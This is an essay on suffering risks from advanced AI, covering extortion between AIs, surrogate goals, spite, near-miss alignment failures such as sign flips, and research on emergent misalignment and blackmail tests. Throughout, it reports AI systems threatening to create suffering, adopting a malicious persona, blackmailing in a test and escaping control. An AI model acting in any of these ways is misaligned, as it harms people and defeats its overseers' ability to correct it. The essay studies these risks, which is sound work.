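These experiments could produce a lot of experience in a short time. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that a mind running twice as fast has twice as much subjective time, and that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. If they are right, a one-minute experiment on a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would last almost two years for its subject. A thousand repetitions would produce almost 2,000 years of experience, and could go unnoticed by anyone outside the computer. Bostrom and Shulman think regulators may therefore have to monitor an AI's private thoughts.

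This route requires that rough models aren't good enough for the AI's purposes. An insurer can predict how many drivers will crash next year without modelling any driver's mind, and much of what an AI wanted to know might be like that. A very intelligent AI might also be better than we are at finding shortcuts. It would have more reason to simulate minds in detail if it wanted to know how a particular opponent would react to an offer, or what creatures might evolve on a planet unlike ours. Even then, a simulation could accurately predict that someone would scream without anything in it feeling pain.

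Sotala and Gloor also think indifference and anthropocentrism could lead to mind crime. Instead of uncooperativeness, they list extortion, in which an AI creates suffering minds to pressure an opponent, and what they call libertarianism regarding computations. In the libertarian case, the first superintelligence does exactly what its makers ask, which is to give every living human a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If one in 100,000 of eight billion owners tortured simulated people, there would be torture on 80,000 planets or in 80,000 galaxies.

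### Why a threat to cause suffering can pay

Extortion requires at least two powerful agents. Tomasik suspects that AI will develop gradually enough for several systems to balance one another for a while. He expects a single power to dominate in the long run, because a ruler that can reprogram its servants need not fear rebellion. If so, extortion would mostly occur before then, unless the dominant power later met aliens.

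Suppose that one AI, A, wants to reduce suffering, and another, B, wants only paperclips. B demands ten of A's planets and says that it will otherwise create a huge number of minds in agony. A considers that outcome as bad as losing 50 planets. If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B would carry out the threat, refusing has an expected cost of

0.4 × 50 = 20 planets,

so A does better to hand over the ten. If A didn't care about suffering, refusing would cost it nothing, and B would have no reason to make the threat. Sotala and Gloor therefore warn against building an AI whose fallback goal, in case its main goal fails, is simply to reduce suffering. Rival AIs could control it by creating suffering.

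B can profit even if A usually refuses. Suppose that carrying out the threat costs B one planet's worth of resources, that B always carries it out when A refuses, and that A, who doubts this, gives in only 20% of the time. B's expected gain is

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 planets.

The threat is worth making, yet four times out of five it ends with B creating the agony.

Once A has refused, B would use up a planet by carrying out the threat and get nothing from A in return. B would go ahead only to protect its reputation for future threats, or because it had bound itself in advance. A could also bind itself, by making itself unable to give in. If B knew this in time, it would have no reason to threaten A. But if B bound itself first, or didn't believe A, neither could back down.

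### Why rivals might fail to reach a deal

A and B would both prefer almost any compromise to B carrying out its threat. Most wars likewise leave both sides worse off than if they had agreed on the eventual result without fighting. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide argues that the reasons rational people fail to make such agreements would also apply to AIs.

One reason is that each side knows things the other doesn't. Suppose that two AIs are competing for 100 planets and that a war would destroy 20 of them. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning the remaining 80, each expects 0.7 × 80 = 56 planets from fighting. No split of 100 planets gives both at least 56, so they fight. If they agreed that their chances were equal, each would expect only 40 from a war, and both would prefer a 50–50 split. They could correct their estimates by showing each other their weapons, but doing so might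 make the weapons easier to defeat.

Two AIs dividing 100 planets might also have different ideas of fairness. One trained to divide things equally would ask for 50, while one trained to divide them according to each side's contribution might ask for 70. Both demands are reasonable, but they add up to 120. The guide suggests that AIs from separate laboratories might have incompatible standards of this kind, and that laboratories could reduce the danger by coordinating.

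Failed bargaining doesn't always cause suffering. Two paperclip maximisers could destroy each other's factories without hurting anyone, if nothing in the factories could feel. Neither would gain anything by torturing minds, because the other wouldn't care. The danger is greater if only one side is compassionate, as an AI aligned with human values might be, because the other could extort concessions by threatening to cause suffering. Extortion is therefore mainly a danger in a future that humane and indifferent AIs share, and it gives the least reason to fear a misaligned AI with no rivals.

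### Surrogate goals

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld devised a way to make threats less harmful in 2016. Tobias Baumann, who classified s-risks by their causes, named it "surrogate goals" a year later. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Bob might threaten to kill Alice unless she pays him. Alice changes her own goals so that she also cares intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across ever exists. If the trick works, Bob will threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses, at worst he makes the sphere rather than killing her.

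In the example of A and B, A's makers could get it to dread B heating an empty rock as much as it dreads B creating agony. If heating the rock used up one of B's planets, as creating agony would, B would still gain 1.2 planets on average by making threats, so it would have no reason to object. But four times out of five, B would heat a rock instead of creating agony.

For this to work, B has to believe that A cares about the rock. The new threat must also be about as easy to carry out and as effective as the old one. If it were less attractive, B would go on threatening to create agony, and if it were more attractive, A would receive more threats. The rock must have nothing on it that can suffer, or B could threaten both goals at once. And A must not neglect everything else to guard rocks. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal that becomes active only when someone makes a threat, though A would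 then need to distinguish threats from ordinary offers to trade, which is difficult.

Some of these conditions conflict. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that we usually learn what others care about by watching what they do. An AI that never does anything about rocks gives its rivals no evidence that it cares about them, and an AI that protects rocks to show that it cares wastes resources. The conflict would disappear if AIs could inspect one another's goals directly. A second obstacle is that B may know better than A how many resources its threats would take. If creating agony takes fewer than A assumes, B will ignore the rock. A could prevent this by making the rock a more tempting target, but then B could extract more from A.

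Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the person the model represents, for example by threatening to spend $100 on advertisements attacking that person's business. In a matching version, the threat is to burn the $100 instead. They wanted the altered model to give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as the original model gave in to the ordinary one.

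Simply explaining the surrogate goal to the model worked badly. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on example responses, came closest to the aim, and a three-step method was nearly as good. In that method, the model first checks whether a scenario contains a money-burning threat. If it does, the model rewrites the threat as an ordinary one in a fresh session, then responds to the rewritten threat in another fresh session, with no sign that the original was harmless.

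The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, because a model that always tried to stop money from burning would be less useful. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour in these scenarios by about 1–5%, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9%.

The models in these experiments, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and they could only give in or refuse. More importantly, no opponent chose which threat to make. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that people can get a model to respond to a harmless threat as if it were a harmful one. The protection depends on whether anyone would then choose the harmless threat, which is still an open question.

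### Spite and the wish to punish

A spiteful AI would value suffering for its own sake, unlike the paperclip maximiser in these examples, which creates suffering only to get something else. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as an intrinsic preference, at least under some conditions, for frustrating what others want. This includes a general wish to harm, hostility towards a particular group and a desire for revenge.

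Almost nobody would give an AI such a preference on purpose, but *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* gives reasons why training might produce one. Spite can be strategically useful. B's threat was hard to believe because carrying it out would gain B nothing, but an AI that enjoyed revenge would have a reason to follow through, so its opponents would be more likely to give in. If developers trained AIs by having them bargain with one another, the vengeful ones might score highest.

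Training could also make an AI spiteful. In a game that one player wins only if the other loses, an AI that wants its opponent to do badly will make much the same moves as one that wants to win, so rewarding wins could produce either goal. Similarly, the agent described earlier could have learned to want either the coin or the place where the coin usually lay. An AI trained on human writing might also pick up human vindictiveness. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide gives the example of Bing's chatbot, which produced vengeful messages in 2023. But a chatbot can write such messages without any lasting wish for revenge, and an s-risk would require a motive that persisted through further training and as the system became powerful.

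Working to make AIs less spiteful might help even if alignment fails, because developers who couldn't give an AI all the right values might still keep out one of the worst. But such efforts could also do harm. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* warns that misaligned competitors may offer an aligned AI worse deals if it seems less spiteful, though the paper considers efforts to reduce spite moderately more likely to help than to harm. The Center's researchers also want to discourage vengefulness without making AIs incapable of deterrence, since an AI that could never retaliate would be an easy target.

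The motive for causing suffering might instead come from people. The guide cites evidence that sadism tends to occur with narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation, so people who would enjoy cruelty may be unusually good at gaining power. The wish to punish is far more common than sadism. Many people think that serious wrongdoers deserve to suffer, even when this deters and reforms nobody. A dictator who held that view and controlled an obedient superintelligence could punish digital copies of his enemies for as long as he liked. That would be a human-led future, so it counts against H, not M.

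### Whether digital minds can suffer

Suffering workers and mind crime both require machines or programs that can feel. An AI that used extortion or acted out of spite could hurt humans or animals instead, but keeping them alive would take more resources than running digital victims, and there would probably be far fewer of them.

Bostrom and Shulman defend substrate independence, the thesis that a mind depends on the right kind of computation, whatever carries it out. They infer that a sufficiently accurate computer copy of a human brain would be conscious. They also think that some AIs quite unlike brains could be conscious, although it isn't obvious whether any present or near-term AI is conscious to some degree. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) calls the opposite view biological essentialism. On this view only living things can be conscious,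 perhaps because consciousness depends on metabolism or on the chemistry of the brain. An essentialist can argue that a simulated brain doesn't feel pain, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. A defender of substrate independence will answer that a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and that a mind is more like a calculation than a storm. Nobody has found a test that settles which view is right.

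Sander Beckers argues in *AAAI* that if an AI can be far more intelligent than any human, and can suffer at all, we have no grounds for saying that its suffering must stay within human limits. He calls suffering beyond those limits "supersuffering". He imagines an AI that learns empathy by reproducing within itself whatever suffering it observes, and that consults every recording of human history before each decision. If it made a million decisions a second, it would experience all recorded suffering a million times a second. Beckers concludes that anyone who accepts these assumptions should support a ban on conscious AI.

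He is right that it would be arbitrary to accept superintelligence as obvious and dismiss supersuffering as absurd, but superintelligence is better supported. We can see how intelligent a system is from the problems it solves, and AI systems already solve many that people can't. We have no similar way to observe suffering, and no one has shown that any machine has suffered at all.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that large language models can't suffer because they lack any equivalent of biological drives and feelings. An animal has to stay fed and unhurt to survive, and its feelings help it do so, whereas a language model has no body to maintain. This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot is in pain when it produces a sentence saying so, but a weaker reason to think that workers an AI might build in the future couldn't suffer. A mining robot that had to find its own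 power and avoid damage would have needs much closer to an animal's, and the AI might have designed it with drives to meet them.

Andreas Mogensen, who derived the threshold view of suffering, argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* (2025) that a being's autonomy could give it moral standing even if it had no welfare. If so, it might be wrong to enslave an autonomous machine that felt nothing. A future full of such enslaved machines could contain a great deal of wrongdoing, but without suffering it would not be an s-risk.

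Other researchers want people to act before anyone knows whether AIs are conscious. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *The AI Welfare Question*, a 2024 paper by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and others argues that the uncertainty itself is a reason to treat AI welfare as a practical issue now. *The AI Welfare Question* also contrasts the growing number of people who take AI welfare seriously with the situation in 2022, when Google fired the engineer Blake Lemoine after he said publicly that its chatbot was sentient. Fernandez and colleagues compare the ways society could be right or wrong about AI consciousness, and judge that the worst mistake would be to think conscious AIs unconscious. In a human-led future, better evidence could correct that mistake, but a misaligned AI might know that its workers were suffering and keep them working anyway.

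The number of possible victims depends heavily on what suffering requires. Sotala and Gloor note that if very simple programs can suffer, an AI might create huge numbers of sufferers without trying. There would be fewer if Metzinger is right that suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, roughly a system's representation of itself as the one bad things are happening to. If an AI runs 10^20 worker programs and all of them can suffer, there are 10^20 possible victims. If suffering requires a self-model and only one program in a million has one, there are 10^14, which is still almost a thousand times the number of humans who have ever lived. If suffering requires a living body, none of the programs can suffer.

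Now suppose that someone gives these views probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50% respectively. The expected number of victims is

0.1 × 10^20 + 0.4 × 10^14 + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 10^19,

and almost all of it comes from the view that this person thinks least likely. Even a biological essentialist who was only 99% confident would be left with a very large number.

But total suffering also depends on how much each victim can suffer. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that many theories of consciousness, taken literally, imply that extremely simple systems are conscious to some degree. But they think those theories or readings may be mistaken, and that a significant degree of consciousness requires a significant amount of computation. If a simple program could suffer only a ten-millionth as much as one with a self-model, the 10^19 expected victims that are simple programs would suffer no more in total than 10^12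 programs with self-models. The self-model view, with 4 × 10^13 expected victims, would then contribute most of the expected suffering.

### Whether an efficient AI would need suffering at all

Even if machines can suffer, an AI might have no use for machines that do. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that it may be easier to design digital minds that achieve important goals without suffering than to spare humans or animals from suffering. Evolution could only modify the nervous systems that animals already had, while an engineer can start from scratch. A factory robot, for example, can stop when a sensor detects too much force, without needing to feel pain. The evolution of pain in animals is therefore weak evidence that pain is the best solution for a designer with more options.

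Even a worker that needed feelings might not need bad ones. The philosopher David Pearce has long argued that dips in happiness could replace pain. In *Avoiding Ethical Catastrophes* (2026), he recalls proposing to re-engineer life on Earth so that "information-sensitive gradients of bliss" replace its present signalling system. Suppose that a robot feels 0 when its drill is working and −10 when the drill overheats. Adding 12 to both figures would make it feel +12 when the drill is working and +2 when the drill overheats. The difference is still 10, so if the robot responds only to differences, it will look after its drill just as carefully without ever suffering.

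This is encouraging if the designer is kind, since avoiding the painful version might then require no sacrifice. An indifferent AI would have no reason to prefer either version, so it would choose whichever used slightly fewer resources, or keep whichever it had tried first. Sotala and Gloor describe a related disagreement about uploaded human minds that work almost constantly. Bostrom worries that anxious or unhappy minds might turn out to be the most productive, while Robin Hanson, the economist who regards AIs as our descendants, expects the workers to be generally happy. But if Hanson is right, they would be happy only because happiness made them more profitable.

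So the possibility that an AI could build workers that feel no pain lowers the risk of suffering among workers, by an amount that nobody can estimate well. It lowers the risk of mind crime less, because an AI that wanted to know how animals evolve would have to include in its simulations whatever made them behave as they do. It doesn't lower the risk from extortion or spite at all, because an AI that wanted to frighten a compassionate rival would deliberately create minds that suffered as much as possible, even if they had no other use.

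### A blind spot in AI governance

Laws and policies on AI say very little about any of this, according to a paper that two authors announced on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026. jonleighton and david-veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, argue that people who govern AI have largely overlooked the intense suffering it could cause, and that the underlying problem is one of values more than technology. The first of them is Jonathan Leighton, who runs the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering. They divide the risks into three categories:

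- *Human misuse of AI* includes repressive surveillance, autonomous weapons, more efficient factory farming, and companies that create suffering AI systems as a by-product of something else.
- *Uncontrolled misaligned AI* includes an AI that exploits people as resources, hurts them to make them obey, or retaliates against them. It also includes a "benevolent" AI that eliminates all sentient life.
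- *Uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values* includes an AI that preserves today's indifference to animals indefinitely, spreads wild animals to other planets, or improves some measure of success that leaves suffering out.

They most want to draw attention to the last category. They write that aligning powerful AI with society's present values "would not amount to genuine moral alignment", because it could make our moral blind spots permanent. For example, the anthropocentric AI that Sotala and Gloor describe could treat every human being well for a million years while running its economy on suffering programs.

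The list mixes dangers of very different sizes. Addictive products and workplace surveillance make many people miserable, but the suffering they cause is far smaller in scale than an s-risk. The list also gives no probabilities, so we can't tell from it whether a misaligned AI would cause more suffering than one aligned with flawed values. Someone choosing between H and M needs that comparison, because an AI that faithfully carried on our present values would belong to H.

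*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) uses the same metaphor to make nearly the opposite complaint. It argues that speculation about the moral status of future machines draws attention away from the harm that algorithms already do to people, and that debates about robot rights risk becoming a form of "moral displacement". This is a fair warning about how people use limited time and political effort, but it has no bearing on whether machines will be able to suffer. The two concerns also overlap, since the first of Leighton and his co-author's categories includes repression and surveillance.

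Leighton and his co-author ask policymakers and developers to prioritize preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect it, keep AI under responsible human control, and cooperate internationally. *The case for suffering focused AI governance*, a forum post that proposes a research field on the subject, suggests starting with policies that people already support for other reasons, such as better monitoring of AI systems, and asking whether they would also reduce suffering. Some of these policies would need changes. For example, a rule that kept humans in charge would guard against a takeover by an indifferent AI, but it would not protect digital workers if their owners preferred not to know whether the workers could feel.

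## Whether an almost aligned AI could be worse than an unaligned one

An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would create miserable minds only as a by-product. An AI that people had tried to give human values would deliberately create minds and shape their lives, and a mistake in its goals could make those lives terrible. In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik calls this danger a near miss, meaning an attempt at alignment that almost succeeds but, because of the remaining error, does more harm than no attempt would have done.

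A near-miss AI doesn't do what its makers intended, so the future it produces is a case of M. If near misses are much worse than paperclips, alignment research that falls short could lower the expected value of M. Someone who cares mainly about suffering therefore can't assume that such research helps.

### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

Tomasik gives two examples and warns that both are oversimplified. In SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect description of human values, a function V that scores every possible future. Its makers tell it to maximise V, but an error reverses the sign, so it maximises −V. Suppose V scores a flourishing galaxy at +100, a galaxy of paperclips at 0 and a galaxy of torment at −100. The flipped AI scores them at −100, 0 and +100, so it creates the torment, which a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to aim for.

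A more accurate description would make the result worse. If V gave no weight to insects, the flipped AI would have no reason to hurt them. Persuading humanity to care about insects would therefore have added astronomical numbers of tormented ants and cockroaches to that future.

In the original version of the story, a cosmic ray flips the sign, and Tomasik notes that error-correcting memory could prevent this. He worries slightly more about human slips, though independent teams could check one another's work. In 2016, for example, an aide to John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff whether a warning from Google was real. Charles Delavan replied that it was "a legitimate email", and hackers got into Podesta's account. Delavan later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Neither the reply he intended nor gibberish would have done any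 harm.

In the MisconfiguredMinds scenario, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of abnormal minds that suffer from something like depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, describes the same kind of failure, in which programming mistakes or loopholes make conditions bad for the creatures they were meant to benefit. He adds that an AI could care about minds in the right way and still do great harm because of some deeper flaw, such as mistaken starting beliefs about the world.

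Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind in MisconfiguredMinds than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause any. But an AI that cared about more kinds of creature could make this case worse too. A human brain has about 85 billion neurons and a cow's about 3 billion, so by a crude estimate an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. If a cow's suffering counts a tenth as much as a human's, a universe of misconfigured cows would contain 2.8 times as much suffering as one of misconfigured humans.

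The safest values to give an AI depend on which error occurs. If a sign flip made the AI pursue the opposite of its values, classical and negative utilitarianism would be equally disastrous, because both rank last a future with as much suffering and as little happiness as possible. An AI that counted only happiness would be safer under a sign flip, because it would merely prevent happiness. But that AI would be dangerous in MisconfiguredMinds. An AI that only minimised suffering would avoid that danger, because it would never try to fill the universe with minds.

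Near misses also happen without AI. Some Buddhists release captive animals as an act of mercy, which has created a trade in catching animals for them to release. Hunters sometimes wait nearby to recapture released birds. This trade exists only because people care about the animals. Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals still prevents more suffering than it causes, but he thinks the balance could be different for a powerful AI because its mistakes could do much more damage.

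### One chance in a million

Tomasik supports that worry with a short calculation. Let 1 stand for the greatest amount of suffering that anyone could create in the part of the universe we can reach. He guesses that the future would by default contain about a millionth of that, or 10^−6. Now suppose that people build concern for suffering into an AI. If it works perfectly, the AI prevents all suffering. If its sign flips, which happens with probability p, the AI creates as much suffering as possible. The expected amount is

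p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

This is more than the default amount whenever p is above one in a million. If p were one in 100,000, trying to prevent suffering would increase expected suffering tenfold.

The result is so extreme because the default future is already close to the minimum possible suffering, which leaves an AI very little to remove and an enormous amount it could add. Someone who wants paperclips is in the opposite position, since the default future contains hardly any paperclips and a flipped AI could remove only those few.

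People who also value happiness can tolerate a much larger risk of a sign flip. Suppose success is worth +1, a sign flip is worth −w, and the default is close to zero. If the probability of a flip is p, the expected value of the attempt is (1 − p) − wp, which is positive when p is below 1/(1 + w). Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally should go ahead unless a flip is more likely than not. For someone who weighs suffering nine times as heavily as happiness, the limit is 10%. The one-in-a-million limit applies only to people who give happiness no weight, or almost none.

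Even for them, the limit depends on the guess about the default future. If that future contained a thousandth of the possible suffering, the limit would be one in a thousand. The calculation also compares an AI that cares about suffering with one whose goals don't involve it, but ordinary human values already include a strong dislike of pain. If developers are going to give an AI those values anyway, a flipped sign would lead to torment even if nobody had argued for more concern about suffering, so the extra concern would add less risk than the calculation implies.

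Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled opinion on whether concern for suffering does more harm than good. He suspects that spreading such concern among people is quite positive, at least among those who might study these questions. He is less sure about trying to give an AI that concern.

Tomasik thinks there is a real but smaller danger that the values of future humans will also drift in dangerous directions. It is smaller because human brains are much alike and very few people would ever want to create as much suffering as possible. An AI might lack that protection. It would surely come to understand what its makers had meant, but it might not care.

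### The curve

Tomasik draws a curve in which near-miss risk peaks somewhere between no alignment research and perfect alignment, much as income tax revenue peaks somewhere between rates of 0% and 100% on the Laffer curve. With no alignment research, the result is something like a paperclip maximiser, and near-miss risk is almost zero because nobody has tried to give the AI human values. With perfect alignment, the risk is zero because the attempt succeeds.

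To illustrate the curve with invented numbers, let x measure alignment research from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Suppose an AI ends up aimed at human values with probability x, and an AI aimed at them still has a serious error with probability 1 − x. The chance of a near miss is then x(1 − x), which is 9% at x = 0.1, 16% at x = 0.2, 25% at x = 0.5 and 9% again at x = 0.9.

A reader who cares only about suffering might conclude that if we are at 0.1, we should stop there, because moving to 0.2 would nearly double the risk. The trouble with this reasoning is that the curve shows only near misses. Tomasik points out that unaligned and fully aligned AIs could also cause astronomical suffering, for example by running programs that can suffer. Suppose that an unaligned AI would cause 10 units of suffering and a fully aligned one 5. Whether more alignment research reduces total suffering depends on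 how bad a near miss is:

| x | Chance of a near miss | Expected suffering if a near miss causes 8 units | Expected suffering if a near miss causes 30 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 9.5 | 13.0 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 8.3 | 13.8 |
| 0.9 | 9% | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If a near miss causes 8 units of suffering, every step towards better alignment reduces total suffering, even while near misses are becoming more common. If it causes 30, early progress increases total suffering and later progress reduces it.

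Tomasik gives two reasons why near misses might not cause the most suffering. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid the worst agonies, such as being tortured or eaten alive, whereas a paperclip maximiser would simulate such agonies if that were useful. Many near-miss AIs might also have such a distorted idea of sentience that they would create far less of it than a fully aligned AI would, and so perhaps less suffering.

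But a few sign flips could outweigh all of this. If 999 near misses in a thousand cause 8 units of suffering and the other one causes a million, the average is about 1,008. Alignment research would then leave less suffering than no research only if x were above about 0.995. Tomasik says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion on whether near misses are the more dangerous kind of failure.

Even a reader who accepted the largest of these figures would have trouble acting on them, because nobody knows which side of the peak we are on. Nobody can choose x = 0 either. Companies train AI systems on human writing and judgements because customers want systems that do as they ask, and they would continue even if every researcher worried about catastrophe resigned. Discouraging careful alignment research might leave us with AIs that careless people had aimed at human values, which are among the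 most likely to be near misses.

### The sign bug of 2019

OpenAI researchers once flipped a sign by accident while training a language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the experiment, in which the researchers trained the model to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. People chose the best of four continuations. The researchers trained a second model to predict these choices and used its predictions as the reward for the first model. A penalty for straying too far from the original model's writing kept the text readable.

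While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote natural English while it was trained to earn the lowest ratings it could. The instructions had told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was. The researchers describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished.

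The bug worked as Tomasik's argument would predict. The researchers had told the raters what to treat as worst, and that became the flipped model's target. The bug also shows that a capable team can make a sign error and not notice it for hours. The researchers suggest a remedy from car factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. If the raters had been able to stop the training, one of them presumably would have.

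This was still a long way from SignFlip. The model could only write text, and it couldn't stop anyone from correcting it. Anyone who read a few lines of its output could tell that something was wrong. To cause an astronomical disaster, a flipped sign would have to survive testing, or appear after testing, in a system powerful enough to stop people from fixing it. We can't tell from one bug in one experiment whether the chance of that is above or below one in a million.

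### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a less obvious kind of reversal. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally behaved well, on 6,000 requests for computer code, paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model, and didn't appear after training on secure code. It also didn't appear when the requests presented the insecure code as educational, so the flawed code can't have been the whole cause.

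Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it wasn't limited to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Training on the incorrect answers in any field made the model broadly misaligned on a set of 44 test questions, while training on the correct answers did not. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

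Reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a score for each answer and no examples to copy, also produced the effect. A score carries very little information, so the researchers took this result to suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains something like it. Some models' visible reasoning referred to taking on a "bad boy" persona.

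To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that had become most active after the bad training, then strengthened each one to see what it did. Ten affected misalignment most. Strengthening one of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

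Later work traces these features to what models learn before anyone tries to align them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for such features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made an aligned model misaligned in up to 62% of its answers, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought them back almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with the features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) strengthens the case by identifying the relevant part of a model before any harmful training, which makes that part more likely to be a cause of misalignment than a result of it.

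Some of the lower rates of misalignment may need another explanation. *Position* (2026), a paper sceptical of such research, reports training models on harmless preferences and then asking them eight open-ended questions 150 times each. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% (54 of 918) counted as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% (47 of 1,039) after training on scatological ones. An earlier experiment with deliberately harmful code had produced a rate of 4.0%. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that a model has picked up a malicious persona. This objection is weaker against the OpenAI results, which included training on correct answers for comparison and found that it didn't cause misalignment.

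In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code, and examples unrelated to alignment could also remove it. The toxic persona feature sometimes revealed a problem before ordinary testing did.

The most relevant finding for the near-miss argument is that a model trained to be helpful also contains a villainous persona, which a little training in an unrelated field can bring out. Good behaviour and something like its opposite do seem to lie close together in today's systems. But this persona is a stock character from fiction who recommends robbing banks, whereas an AI that minimised V would systematically search for the worst possible future. The experiments also don't show that these models have lasting goals, or that a superintelligent AI would have the same structure. The repair worked because the researchers controlled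 the training, and they might not be able to retrain a superintelligence that had escaped their control.

### How far alignment training carries over

Most failures of alignment are probably less dramatic than a reversal. A model may learn to behave well in the situations its developers thought of and behave differently elsewhere. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, the company's AI model, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

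An experiment in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* shows how this can mislead developers. One test gave a model an opportunity to blackmail someone. Training on situations very similar to the test made blackmail much rarer, but didn't improve the model's results on a separate, broader assessment of alignment. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the model much safer than it was.

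Other methods worked better. Anthropic found that training on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why, improved alignment in situations very unlike the training material. So did training on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably and on conversations in which Claude advised someone facing an ethical problem. The company's impression is that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than showing examples of it.

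These findings are more relevant to MisconfiguredMinds than to SignFlip. If good behaviour fails to carry over to a new situation, the result may be indifference or confusion, and nothing suggests it would usually be cruelty. But an AI designing new kinds of mind would face a situation unlike anything in its training. Its idea of happiness might match ours in every case anyone had tested and still be wrong for a mind that worked differently from a human one.

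Nobody can say where we are on Tomasik's curve, partly because developers can't test a model in every situation, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges. They rely on proxies instead, and OpenAI considers how well the results carry over to unfamiliar situations a central research question. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considered most language models of the time "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Lindsey adds that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so developers may catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes.

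### Keeping away from the worst goals

If the danger lies in being close to −V, designers could try to stay further away from it. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) proposes this as a principle of AI design. A hyperexistential risk, in Yudkowsky's sense, is the risk of a fate worse than death, and so worse than an AI that quickly kills everyone and fills the universe with paperclips. An AI with an exact description of human values violates the principle, because changing one sign would be enough to bring about such a fate. Anyone who wanted to extort something from the AI could also use the description to work out what to threaten.

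Yudkowsky first considers adding a decoy. Besides V, the AI's goals would include a term W that gives its lowest score to somebody writing a certain meaningless string of characters on a piece of paper. Suppose torment scores −100 and the paper scores −1,000. If the sign flips, the AI gains far more from the paper than from torment, so it fills the universe with pieces of paper, which is no worse than paperclips. The surrogate goals that Caspar Oesterheld devised to deflect threats rely on a similar trick.

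Yudkowsky thinks this version would fail, because a capable AI would have an incentive to remove W from any successor it built. Nobody has a reason to write that string except that the AI disvalues it, so the AI's surest way to prevent the string from being written is to build a successor that doesn't disvalue it. Designers could instead choose something harmless that would occasionally happen anyway, so that deleting W wouldn't prevent it. It would also have to be easy to prevent, or a properly working AI might neglect everything else to prevent it.

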